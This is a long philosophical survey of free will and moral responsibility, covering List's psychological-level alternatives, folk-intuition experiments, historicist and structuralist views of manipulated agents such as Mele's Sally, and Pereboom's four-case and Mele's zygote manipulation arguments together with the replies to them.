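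Despite these objections, Frankfurt's example makes it doubtful that losing an alternative can excuse someone when the loss has no effect on what he does. Greedy Mara would have no better excuse for keeping the wallet if she learned that a device in her brain had been ready to stop her from returning it. But if determinism is true, the same causes that produced her decision also ruled out the alternatives. A compatibilist therefore needs a further account of why she can still be responsible for a decision with such causes, for example Fischer and Ravizza's theory of reasons-responsiveness.

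### Possibility at the level of psychology

Christian List thinks we can have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic. In *Mechanical Choices* (2022), he rejects the conditional analysis as too weak to support free will. His own theory distinguishes between levels of description. We can describe Mara physically, as a vast number of particles, or psychologically, in terms of what she wants, believes and intends. Her psychological state cannot change unless her physical state changes. But many physical states can realise the same psychological state, just as a picture on a screen can stay the same when a few pixels change slightly.

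Suppose Mara is deciding whether to return a wallet, and is torn between her conscience and her need for rent money. Two physical states, A and B, could both realise exactly this state of mind. They differ only in the positions of a few charged particles in her brain. Deterministic laws of physics lead from A to her returning the wallet and from B to her keeping it.

| Physical state at noon | Psychological state at noon | What physics allows next | What Mara does |
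|---|---|---|---|
| A | Torn | Only one outcome | Returns the wallet |
| B | Torn | Only one outcome | Keeps the wallet |

The psychological description is the same in both rows, so it leaves both choices open. If three quarters of the physical states that realise her torn state led her to return the wallet, the best psychological theory would give her a 75 percent chance of returning it, even though the physics would be deterministic.

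List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that the possibilities relevant to free will are the ones at the psychological level, and that they are real. Political scientists explain votes, and economists explain purchases, by assuming that people choose from several options. If our best explanations of human behaviour need these options, List thinks we have good reason to believe that they exist. He therefore rejects the consequence argument's inference from what physics rules out to what a person cannot choose.

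*No Easy Compatibilism* objects that Mara, besides being torn, is in a particular physical state at noon, say A. If we hold fixed the actual past and the laws, she can only return the wallet. To find a possible future in which she keeps it, we have to imagine that she was in B instead, which means letting the past vary. Compatibilists let the past vary when they deny step 4 of the consequence argument, but List does not present his theory in this way or defend the denial.

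The paper compares Mara to someone playing a video game. The player sees one state of the game, from which two outcomes seem possible. Two strings of code could have produced what she sees, and each leads to only one outcome. If she learned which string was running, she would conclude that one of the outcomes had never been available. On this view, more than one outcome seems possible in List's example only because the psychological description includes so little.

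List has also argued that the consequence argument involves a category mistake, because it applies the psychological idea of having a choice to statements about physics. *No Easy Compatibilism* replies that we can have a choice about things that are not psychological, such as whether there is beer in the fridge. A physicist who presses a button may likewise have a choice about whether there is an electron in a collider. And if nobody has a choice about the physical events that make up an action, it is hard to see how anyone could have a choice about the action.

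List can answer that the openness is more than a gap in somebody's knowledge. Even a complete account of Mara's wants, beliefs and intentions would leave both choices open, and this is a fact about how her psychology works. This answer seems right, and the video game comparison does not refute it. If the same picture on the screen can lead to two outcomes, the picture does not settle the outcome, even for a player who knows the code.

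But this kind of openness does not give Mara control over which choice she makes. Whether her brain is in state A or B determines her choice, and by hypothesis this makes no difference to anything she wants, believes or intends. Van Inwagen's replays of an undetermined choice raised the same problem. List also requires an agent's intention to make a difference to what she does, and Mara's intention to return the wallet meets that requirement. But this does not explain why she formed that intention rather than the opposite one.

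List's theory has a different problem with people who are not torn. He says he predictably orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants because he prefers it, but could still choose otherwise. He also thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which Luther was not prepared to do. If these preferences and values settle what the two men do, their psychological states leave only one choice open. To say they could have chosen otherwise, List has to ignore their preferences and values when he works out what is possible for them. This comes close to saying that they would have chosen otherwise if they had wanted to, which is the analysis he hoped to improve on.

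### What non-philosophers think

List believes his insistence on alternatives fits the common-sense picture of a free choice as a fork in the road. He cites a 2025 article by Mark Carstensen and colleagues, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen reports two experiments on the same question.

In one study, 158 people without a philosophy degree read about imaginary universes. In the deterministic universe, earlier events completely cause everything that happens. A man named Louis decides to have French fries for lunch or, in another version, to marry his girlfriend, and if time went back to just before the decision, he would decide the same way every time. Only 31.7 percent of participants thought free will was possible in this universe, compared with 89.3 percent for a universe in which earlier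 events do not completely cause later ones and 61.9 percent for one that runs on probabilities.

Many participants misunderstood the stories. About half took determinism to mean that people's beliefs and desires have no effect on what they do, although the story stated that they do. Others thought Louis might have decided differently given the same past. Carstensen excluded these answers, which removed 68 percent of the responses about the deterministic universe. Of the 50 that remained, 42 percent allowed free will, compared with about 90 percent for each of the other two universes. Only 31 participants understood both stories they read. Of these, 20 thought free will was possible without determinism but not with it, and seven thought it was possible either way.

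The second experiment, with 132 participants, compared physicalists, who think everything is physical, with dualists, who think the mind is separate and non-physical. At first, physicalists seemed less willing to allow free will in a deterministic world. But they were also more likely to think determinism means beliefs and desires have no effect. Once Carstensen removed the answers of people who had misunderstood, the difference disappeared, and 34 percent of the remaining 58 answers allowed free will.

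These results suggest that most people who understand determinism think it rules out free will, but a large minority disagree. The wording may have influenced participants' answers, since the first experiment's story said that Louis's decision "had to happen", which could sound like compulsion. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, by Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves, also reports mostly incompatibilist answers. But in a discussion on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Sam Murray says that he, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis have found that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. If so, many people may have no settled view that philosophers can appeal to.

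Carstensen asked about free will, not responsibility, and used decisions that call for neither praise nor blame. A compatibilist who follows Frankfurt could accept all of Carstensen's figures and say that Louis lacks free will in the ordinary sense, but that he would still be to blame if he had stolen the fries.

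## Does it matter how the agent came by its states?

A woman who wakes with an implanted wish to return wallets may have the same psychology when she acts as a woman who has always been honest. Both may endorse their motives, act on their values and respond sensibly to reasons. According to structuralism, or internalism, they are then equally responsible, because ownership and responsibility depend only on an agent's psychology at the time. According to historicism, or externalism, ownership and responsibility also depend on how the agent acquired that psychology.

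The dispute is about direct responsibility, which does not rest entirely on responsibility for something earlier. Both sides can agree that history matters in cases like the drunk driver's.

Frankfurt is the best-known structuralist. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, quotes Frankfurt's view that if someone acts on a desire he wholeheartedly supports, and the desire fits well with the rest of his mind, "it makes no difference" to his responsibility how he came to have it. Frankfurt accepted that this applies to manipulated people too. Cyr, in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, quotes Frankfurt's claim that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character, and that this person is then responsible for the choices it leads to. Frankfurt made an exception for a manipulator who keeps interfering with his victim's mind, but held that a victim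 who is given a stable character and then left alone may act freely.

Frankfurt's reason was that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. If nature can give a person her character without removing her responsibility, he saw no reason why someone who deliberately gave her the same character would remove it. Watson argued that compatibilists in particular must accept this, because people could meet any compatibilist's sufficient conditions for responsibility in a deterministic world, and a powerful enough being could have designed that world.

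### Ann and Beth, Chuck and Sally

Alfred Mele, a leading historicist, has been constructing counterexamples to Frankfurt's claim since the 1990s. Cyr discusses one of them in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy. Beth has refined these values through years of reflection, and she believes long days in the office would destroy the breadth and depth of her life.

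Ann and Beth work under the same dean, who wants Beth to be more like Ann. He hires psychologists and brainwashers without telling either woman. The psychologists trace Ann's productivity to her peculiar hierarchy of values, and the brainwashers install the same hierarchy in Beth and erase everything that competes with it. Beth then stays late to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before. We assume that Ann works freely, but it is much less clear that Beth does, although the same values now motivate them both.

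Mele's other pair of cases involves murder. As a young man, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals, but he sometimes felt guilty or squeamish and occasionally thought of stopping. He wanted to be someone who does as he pleases and rejects morality as a system for weaklings. So he performed cruel acts more and more often, until he had removed the source of his guilt. He now enjoys killing without reservation, and stalks and kills a homeless man named Don.

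Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on earth. She was self-centred and somewhat cruel as a teenager, but she worked hard to change, and her values now leave no room for even a desire to hurt anyone seriously. While she sleeps, psychologists erase these values and replace them with copies of Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason to hold back as long as she can get away with it, so she makes a plan and kills him that afternoon. The following night the psychologists undo their work, and she wakes up as kind as ever. (Mele has told this story several times, and in some versions he calls her Beth.)

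### The historicist argument

We can set out the argument from Chuck and Sally as follows:

1. When they kill, Chuck and Sally have the same values and the same capacities to reflect, decide and respond to reasons.
2. Chuck is morally responsible for killing Don.
3. Sally is not morally responsible for killing George.
4. If responsibility depended only on such values and capacities, either both of them would be responsible or neither would.
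5. Therefore, responsibility also depends on how an agent came to have her values and capacities.

A structuralist might say the argument leaves out Sally's memories. She remembers years of kindness, so her murderous desire may fit less well with the rest of her mind than Chuck's does with his. A historicist can answer by supposing that the psychologists replaced her memories too. But then we may doubt whether the killer is still Sally, rather than a copy of Chuck in her body. Frankfurt would reject the third premise.

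Mele generalises from cases like Sally's. He argues that someone does not act freely, and is not responsible for what she does, if all of these conditions hold:

- For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do this kind of thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the action attractive to her.
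- As a result, either she cannot bring herself to do anything else, in the sense in which Luther reportedly could not, or only her implanted values enable her to.

These conditions are demanding because milder manipulation seems to leave people responsible. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. He has a couple of medium-strength urges to snack on an average day, and he gives in on about one day in ten. If a prankster flashes a subliminal message that gives him one more urge of the same strength, and he gives in, he seems as responsible for that snack as for his others.

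Mara's implanted wish could resemble either Carl's urge or Sally's new values. If she was already fairly honest and could easily have ignored the wish, the wallet's owner has reason to thank her. If someone had to erase her lifelong contempt for other people's property to implant the wish, Mele would say she deserves no credit.

Mele requires only that a responsible agent lack a certain kind of past, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require agents to take responsibility for the mechanisms that move them. Mele doubts that it matters in itself how someone comes to see herself as responsible. Suppose surgeons change the mind of Phil, the philosopher who thinks nobody is responsible for anything, by implanting the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele thinks it would be hard to persuade most readers that Phil deserves no credit because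 he did not learn the belief from experience.

### A manipulator or a storm

Historicists disagree about why manipulation excuses Sally. On bypassing views, including Mele's, she is excused because the psychologists changed her values without engaging her capacities to examine, endorse and revise them. If they had tried to argue her out of her kindness, she could have argued back. On manipulator-focused views, she is excused because she was carrying out somebody else's will.

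In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) compare these explanations using a natural accident. Natalie is as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house transforms her values overnight. She then deliberates much as Sally did and kills her neighbour. The storm bypasses Natalie's capacities just as the psychologists bypassed Sally's. If Natalie has as good an excuse as Sally, then Sally's excuse cannot depend on there being a manipulator.

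Xiaofei Liu defends the manipulator-focused view with a different example. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals randomly shape his character and prompt his thoughts, but he thinks like an ordinary person and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He kills a woman named White. Liu sees no relevant difference between Plum and anyone else in a deterministic world. If bypassing theorists excuse Plum, Liu argues, they must excuse everyone in such a world and give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must also do so when a manipulator sends the same signals.

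De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly reverse his values, as in Sally's case, we can excuse him without excusing everyone, because determinism does not do this to ordinary people or prevent them from examining their values. If the signals only prompt him to think about his situation, as a friend's remark might, he can be responsible whether they come from a machine or a person. This answers Liu, whose dilemma seems convincing only if we imagine a powerful influence in one half and a weak one in the other. De Marco suggests that between these extremes, responsibility may diminish gradually as the change becomes more severe.

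Manipulator-focused views also have trouble with manipulators who make mistakes. Robyn Repko Waller proposes that a person deserves less blame for an action if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. De Marco and Cyr imagine that the psychologists want Sally to kill George, but she kills another neighbour, Henry, instead. Nobody but Sally intended Henry's death, so Waller's proposal does not reduce her blame for it. Yet she seems to have the same excuse as when she kills George. Waller's proposal also implies that someone deserves slightly less blame for eating a chocolate bar if a friend suggested it.

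Gideon Yaffe emphasises instead that a manipulator tracks his victim's development and would correct any departure from the plan. This explains why a ruler who raises a child in a dark room to make it docile limits the child's possible lives more than an accident with the same effect would. But Sally's excuse would be no weaker if the psychologists had died right after the operation.

Bypassing views handle all these cases better. But someone whose whole life a designer planned before he was born may have used his capacities normally as he grew up, so these views do not explain why many people would excuse him too. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive result. The psychologists still matter in another way, because Sally can hold them accountable and demand an apology, while Natalie has nobody to blame. Similarly, a captain who throws his cargo overboard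 has someone else to hold accountable if he did it because of pirates rather than a storm.

### Why people excuse a manipulated agent

The historicist argument relies on the judgement that Sally is not responsible, so it matters what leads people to make such judgements. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, asked 240 people to read about Bill, who hates Mrs White. He considers his options calmly, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Half the participants read that a scientist, Dr Z, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and secretly raised him to want Mrs White dead. The others read that Dr Z had planned this, but a family adopted Bill at the last minute and he came to hate her by chance.

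Of those who read that Dr Z never carried out his plan, 91 percent agreed that Bill killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 36 percent of those who read about the manipulation. Sripada also asked participants whether Bill had acted on false or restricted information, and whether the killing conflicted with the person he was deep down. Their answers accounted for 82 percent of the difference in judgements about his freedom, and manipulation had no statistically significant effect beyond them.

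Another 120 people read the manipulation story with an extra paragraph in which Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs White, and was not acting on an irresistible impulse. This time 66 percent agreed that he killed her of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people excuse Bill because they think manipulation has damaged his mind, not because they think he needed ultimate control over his values. If so, a compatibilist can explain their judgements without adding a historical condition.

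The figures make the experiments' support for this conclusion look firmer than it is. One question about Bill's deeper self asked whether he killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and another whether Dr Z constrained him. Someone who excused Bill because another person had shaped his life could agree with both without thinking his mind was damaged. Participants may also have first decided that Bill was unfree and then inferred that he was not acting as his real self. Even with the extra paragraph, significantly fewer people judged Bill free than when Dr Z had left him alone. Björnsson notes in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that David Rose and colleagues had already criticised Sripada's use of the same statistical method in related work.

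In later experiments, people also held manipulated agents less responsible, but the experiments do not establish why. De Marco and Cyr discuss two stories about a businessman from a series by Murray and Lombrozo. In one, someone drugs him so that he desperately wants to kill. In the other, a nut falls into his coffee and he overturns the table, killing the person in front of him, because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. De Marco and Cyr note that the drug also changes the man far more than the nut does, so comparing the stories does not isolate the effect of having a manipulator. Bill's story does not directly test Mele's view either, because Dr Z raised Bill from infancy and so had no settled adult values to erase.

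### Agents without a past

If a person could be responsible without any past, it would be harder to insist that responsibility requires the right kind of past. Michael McKenna imagines Suzie, a psychologically healthy woman who has just come into existence but is indistinguishable from an ordinary thirty-year-old. Cyr extends the example by making her an exact duplicate of Ann, with false memories of years spent doing philosophy. When Suzie stays late to review a manuscript, she acts for the same reasons as Ann and with the same capacities.

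McKenna (2012) defended Frankfurt's view in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, arguing that historicists had not refuted it. He suggested that Ann is responsible for more things than Beth or Suzie, because she is also responsible for having become the person she is. This could explain our unease about treating Ann and Beth alike, even if they are equally responsible for the evening's work.

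Mele has considered several such agents. Athena magically comes into existence with a complete set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any value she rejects. Davidson held that a mind needs the right causal history to have beliefs about anything, so on his view Athena would not have thoughts at all. "Minutelings" are cloned bodies whose makers keep them unconscious for years and then give them a living person's psychological profile. They wake and live for at most a minute, just long enough to make a morally important decision. Mele does not know whether a minuteling would be responsible for that decision.

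Mele argues that his theory is compatible with either answer. Neither Athena nor a minuteling has lost any long-standing values, so neither meets his conditions for being excused. A historicist can therefore hold Suzie responsible and still excuse Sally. Ishtiyaque Haji similarly holds that a responsible agent need not have a past, but if she has one, it must be of the right sort.

This position is consistent, but its defenders must explain why losing earlier values should excuse someone when never having had any does not. A historicist could say that the psychologists overrode Sally's own character, whereas Suzie had no earlier character for her makers to override. Structuralists can reply that this difference explains why the psychologists wronged Sally but doesn't explain why she has less control over the killing.

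### Luck in one's first character

Cyr's argument against historicism relies on children rather than imaginary adults. It concerns what Thomas Nagel called constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person one is:

1. Agents whose characters are entirely a matter of luck can be responsible for what they do.
2. There is no relevant difference between these agents and agents like Beth, whose manipulators gave them the characters they act from.
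3. Therefore, agents like Beth can be responsible for what they do.

The first premise follows if ordinary people are responsible for anything. Anyone who is responsible for some of their actions must have had a first such action, perhaps at four or five years old, and they were not yet responsible for any of the character that led to it. If it is vague when responsibility begins, we can take the first clear case.

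The second premise is more controversial. Beth has an adult's capacities, but Cyr thinks that if this makes a difference, it should make her more responsible than a child. He also compares two children with the same capacities. Little Tony performs his first responsible action when he is kind to his sister. Little Anton has exactly the same mind and does the same thing, but somebody gave him Tony's values shortly beforehand. Cyr sees no basis for crediting only Tony.

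A historicist may object that Beth, unlike a child, has lost values she helped to shape. Cyr replies with Nomy Arpaly's examples of people who change without choosing to. As they age, some lose their taste for parties and come to value hard work. Others begin to value parenthood the moment an unwanted child is born, or find or lose religion through extreme loneliness and pain. We do not usually think such people stop being responsible.

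Most of these changes are less extreme than Sally's, because they leave the person with many of her old values, which can still support a different choice. But some conversions might be as sudden and complete as Sally's. Historicists who excuse Natalie would have to excuse a kind person who became cruel through such a conversion, and deny credit to a cruel person who became kind through one. That is a problem for their view, because many people would praise the reformed person for what he does next.

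Mele answers that even very young children have some control over their values, because they learn from the consequences of what they do, but not yet enough to make them responsible. His 2025 paper describes Mickey, a nice little boy on the verge of his first responsible action, and Mike, a rascal. If manipulators replaced Mike's values with copies of Mickey's overnight, Mele would be very reluctant to give Mike credit for a kind act the next morning. If they gave Mickey copies of Mike's values instead, it would seem unfair to blame Mickey for being gleefully unkind.

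McKenna disagrees about such children. He thinks the values they start with are "just dumb luck", so how they acquired them does not matter, although some values may be too objectionable for moral agency. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, he now argues for combining a historical requirement for developed agents with a nonhistorical theory of toddlers. Mele counts this combination as historicist, since a view is historicist if it allows anyone to be excused because of their history.

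Mele's judgement about Mickey is appealing, but it may rest on our sympathy for a mistreated child. Mele does not treat children as counterexamples to structuralism, because they have no long-standing values to lose. His best cases are adults like Sally, who had succeeded in making herself kind.

### How responsible is Sally?

Some structuralists hold Sally fully responsible. Manuel Vargas judges that Beth, who becomes evil for a day in a similar case, is responsible for that day's evils because she has the necessary control and acts with ill will. David Brink describes Fig, a woman whose psychosis has left her unable to respond adequately to reasons. A manipulator restores her ability to do so, and she then kills Professor Plum. Brink thinks it would be strange to excuse her just because somebody else had made her capable of responsible choice. His example shows that manipulation can create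 responsibility, but it differs from Sally's case because Sally gains no such ability and instead loses the values that would have kept her from killing.

In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr defends a compromise he calls history-sensitive structuralism, on which an agent's present make-up determines whether she is responsible at all, but her history affects how responsible she is. Chuck had a good deal of control over becoming a killer, and Sally had none. Cyr thinks that because Sally has her character by luck, she has less control over the actions it leads to. She is therefore only slightly responsible for killing George, as a young child is for a first unkind act.

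This theory accounts for differences of degree more easily than Mele's conditions do. Suppose we make Carl's subliminal messages gradually stronger until he can no longer resist them. Cyr can say that Carl's responsibility declines as their influence grows, whereas Mele has not explained how to avoid a sudden change from full responsibility to none. The theory also explains how a manipulated person can become more responsible over time. Mele accepts that Beth may be responsible for acting on her implanted values a year later, once she has lived with and embraced them. For Cyr, she is slightly responsible from the first evening and becomes more so as she examines and reshapes those values.

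But luck in one's character probably doesn't always reduce control over one's actions. An archer born with a steady hand may control her arrows as well as one who trained for years, and Sally plans and carries out the murder as skilfully as Chuck would have. Cyr can reply that responsibility also requires control over the values that gave Sally her goal. But this is close to the historicists' view, and he still needs to explain why lacking that control only reduces her responsibility and never removes it.

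Craig Agule offers structuralists another explanation. He thinks both blame and sympathy are appropriate responses to wrongdoers with bad histories, and that the conflict between them can make us uneasy even if the person is fully responsible. This may be true of someone whose terrible childhood made him cruel. It is less convincing about Sally, because the psychologists' interference seems to be a reason not to blame her for the murder at all, not just a reason to feel sorry for her.

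Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability helps explain why both sides can seem right. On the afternoon of the murder, killing George expresses what Sally values, so anyone she meets has good reason to fear her and judge her cruel, however she became so. But when we hold her accountable, we also ask what we could fairly have expected of her. Before the operation, she had done everything anyone could reasonably ask to avoid becoming a killer, and she had no chance to resist what the psychologists did. When she wakes the next morning, horrified by what she remembers, it would be unfair to punish her as we would punish Chuck.

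## Arguments that internal states are never enough

Historicists can excuse Sally, whose values changed overnight, and still hold ordinary people responsible even if determinism is true. Two arguments challenge both this position and Frankfurt's. According to the manipulation argument, a person in a deterministic world could meet every compatibilist condition on psychology and history and still not be responsible. According to Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true.

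### Four ways to make Professor Plum a murderer

Derk Pereboom's version of the manipulation argument concerns Professor Plum, who kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. (Liu later used the same names in his story about the radio signals.) Plum meets the conditions that several leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, and he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He would respond to some reasons not to kill. He can also grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them, which is R. Jay Wallace's condition. Pereboom describes four ways in which Plum might have come to commit the murder:

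- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain remotely. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without their intervention he would not have killed her.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists create Plum and programme him at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time. Years later, this reasoning leads inevitably to the murder.
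- **Case 3.** Strict training at home and in his community makes Plum egoistic to the same degree, with the same result.
- **Case 4.** Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world, and he comes to reason in the same way and commits the same murder.

In the 2001 version of Case 1, the scientists could produce all of Plum's states from moment to moment. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, and other critics argued that this made Plum different from ordinary people, since someone under constant control may not be an agent at all. Pereboom later replaced the constant control with the button.

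Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. It shouldn't matter whether the scientists act a moment before the decision or decades earlier, or whether parents and teachers shape Plum instead. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases.

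Unlike the consequence argument, this one does not depend on whether Plum could have decided otherwise, so compatibilists who think responsibility doesn't require that ability still have to answer it.

### The goddess and the zygote

Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses a single case. A goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She therefore creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman named Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action at that time will bring about the event.

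De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the general form of such arguments:

1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the action.
2. There is no difference relevant to responsibility between this agent and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, ordinary people in deterministic worlds are not responsible for their actions.

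The second premise is especially plausible in Ernie's case, because Diana finishes her work before he is born. Ernie grows up, learns from experience and revises his values as other people do. If an identical zygote had formed naturally in an otherwise identical world, the man who grew from it would think the same thoughts as Ernie and do the same thing for the same reasons. If Ernie is not responsible, it is hard to see how this man could be.

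We might excuse Ernie only because we so readily blame Diana. To test this, Mele suggests imagining that Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible either.

Patrick Todd thinks incompatibilists need only a weaker first premise, that Ernie deserves somewhat less blame than usual. If there is no relevant difference between him and other people, determinism would reduce everyone's blame, and Todd thinks this would refute compatibilism. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney disagree. They argue that compatibilists can accept that determinism makes people less blameworthy and still hold that people can be responsible in a deterministic world.

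In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Todd asks whether manipulators could justifiably blame the people they have set up. His main example is a God who creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill Jones for selfish reasons. It would be very strange for this God to blame Ernie. A compatibilist can say that God lacks the standing to blame him, just as an accomplice might. Todd argues that this explanation fails and we should conclude that Ernie is not to blame at all. But as Matt King points out, if Ernie is not to blame, then everybody who blames him is equally mistaken, and this would not explain why it seems worse for God to blame him than for Jones's family to do so.

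### Accepting that Plum may be responsible

Michael McKenna calls a reply "hard-line" if it rejects the premise that the manipulated agent is not responsible, and "soft-line" if it finds a relevant difference between that agent and ordinary people. He prefers a hard-line reply to Pereboom because an incompatibilist can usually rewrite the story to remove the difference a soft-line reply relies on.

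McKenna considers Pereboom's cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum has grown up normally and can feel remorse, pride or mixed feelings about what he has done. Someone who has not decided whether determinism rules out responsibility has no decisive reason to say that Plum is not responsible. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, that person should be equally undecided about Case 1. McKenna thinks this stalemate is enough for compatibilists, because their opponents are the ones trying to prove their view.

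Sofia Jeppsson argues that our judgements depend on whose point of view we take. The doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager* is a hologram whose programme ultimately determines what he does. Viewers usually treat him as responsible, because they follow his decisions from his own perspective and think about his reasons. Jeppsson suggests considering Plum in the same way. Even if he knew about the manipulation, he would still have to weigh his reasons and decide whether to kill White. When we put ourselves in his place, we are less inclined to excuse him.

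Dwayne Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, objects that the facts about Plum's reasons and about the scientists are both true, so we should not ignore either. He adds that a manipulated person's perspective can be badly mistaken. Suppose the scientists stimulate Plum's brain to make him feel as if he is walking on a beach while he is sitting in their laboratory. We would trust the facts about the laboratory over his experience. Moore thinks we should likewise trust the facts about the manipulation over Plum's sense that he is deciding freely.

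Moore is right that we need to consider both sets of facts, and Jeppsson's comparison with television does not show that we may ignore the programme. But the beach example is less convincing. Plum is wrong about the beach because there is no beach, whereas he really does weigh money against White's life and choose the money. He may have false beliefs about where his selfishness came from, but a compatibilist like Frankfurt does not base Plum's responsibility on them.

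Moore's main argument begins with a scientist who attaches a device to Plum's arm that makes the arm fire a gun at White. Nobody would hold Plum responsible. The scientist then moves her intervention back through his nervous system, one neuron at a time. She first stimulates the neurons that control his arm, then makes him form a sudden intention, and later gives him a desire and selfish reasons. Finally, she makes him endorse the desire. Moore sees no step at which one more intervention could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible at the end.

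The steps are small, but together they make a large difference. When the device moves Plum's arm, his reasons have no effect on whether White dies. By the end, the killing depends on how he weighs his reasons, and he would have spared her if he had a good enough reason to. We could use similar steps to argue that nobody ever grows up, since one more day never turns a child into an adult.

A series of similar cases can also be used to argue that a manipulated agent is responsible. Maria Sekatskaya starts with a colleague who tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White. In successive versions, a neuroscientist impersonates the colleague, makes Plum hallucinate the conversation, implants a false memory of it, or produces the desire directly. If Plum is responsible in the first case and no step removes his responsibility, he is responsible in the last. Moore replies that we should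 ask in every case whether forces beyond Plum's control completely caused him to act. But compatibilists deny that this is the right test, so Moore needs to argue for it.

### Finding a relevant difference

Hard-line replies apply to all four of Pereboom's cases and to Ernie. They are hardest to accept in Case 1, because Plum would not have killed White if the scientists had left him alone. Soft-line replies avoid this difficulty, but most do not apply to every case.

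One suggestion is that Plum is not responsible because he is carrying out somebody else's plan. This could excuse him in Cases 1 and 2, and could also excuse Ernie. It applies less clearly to Case 3, since a community that wants Plum to be selfish need not want him to kill anyone. Pereboom replies that Plum would still not be responsible if a machine without an intelligent designer manipulated him. Another suggestion is that the scientists bypass Plum's capacity to evaluate his own motives. This may excuse him in Case 1, but in the other cases he can develop and use that capacity as he grows up, and so can Ernie.

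Latham and Tierney think manipulation differs relevantly from determinism because a manipulator singles out one person, whereas determinism applies to everyone. Moore answers by imagining billions of manipulators, each controlling a different person. It would be odd if Plum became responsible for killing White because other scientists had started manipulating everyone else.

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Andrei Buckareff (2025) argues more radically that Plum does not even decide to kill White in Case 1. He draws on Christopher Peacocke's example of a deviant causal chain, in which a neurophysiologist produces exactly the movements a person intends to make. Many philosophers think that when the chain runs through somebody else's intentional actions in this way, the person does not perform the movements intentionally.

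Buckareff thinks the same thing happens to Plum's deliberation. On his account, someone exercises intentional agency only if she forms an intention in response to reasons and then guides the process to completion. Plum begins with his own intention to make up his mind about White. But the scientists intervene to ensure that he decides the way they want, so they are the ones guiding the process. In Case 4 nobody intervenes, and Plum guides his own deliberation even if determinism is true.

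Buckareff argues that the scientists' intention does not have to match Plum's for them to interfere with his agency. Plum intends only to settle the question, while the scientists intend him to settle it in favour of murder. If Maria intends to give money to Oxfam and a neuroscientist takes over to make sure that she gives to some famine charity or other, the neuroscientist has still interfered with her agency.

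Pereboom defends Case 1 by arguing that ordinary events often change how selfishly people reason without destroying their agency. Hearing that the home team has lost may make someone less charitable for a while, and news of a prize may make someone more generous. Buckareff answers that in these examples nobody intervenes to guarantee a particular decision. But suppose a friend tells Plum about his prize because she knows that he will then give money to charity. Plum surely still decides to give the money. Buckareff could reply that the friend gives Plum news to respond to, whereas the scientists change his brain directly. That difference is real, but it concerns how the influence works rather than the intention behind it. It is also doubtful that the scientists stop Plum from guiding his deliberation by pressing a button once before it begins.

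Even if Buckareff is right, his argument applies only to Case 1. He leaves open what to say about Cases 2 and 3 and about Ernie. He accepts that Pereboom could start from Case 2, but thinks Pereboom's argument would then lose much of its intuitive force.

Some critics doubt that determinism explains our judgements about manipulation. De Marco and Cyr adapt an example of Mele's in which manipulators turn a kind woman, Paru, into a killer overnight. Her world is not deterministic. Until she decides, she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or fall unconscious, and she kills the first neighbour. Paru seems to have as good an excuse as Sally, although nothing determined her choice. This suggests that sudden manipulation can excuse people for reasons unrelated to determinism.

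The replies differ in the cases they cover:

| Reply | Cases of Plum it covers | Does it cover Ernie? |
|---|---|---|
| We have no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible (McKenna) | All four | Yes |
| We should judge him from his own point of view (Jeppsson) | All four | Yes |
| He carries out a manipulator's plan | 1 and 2, and perhaps 3 | Yes |
| The manipulators bypass his capacities | 1 | No |
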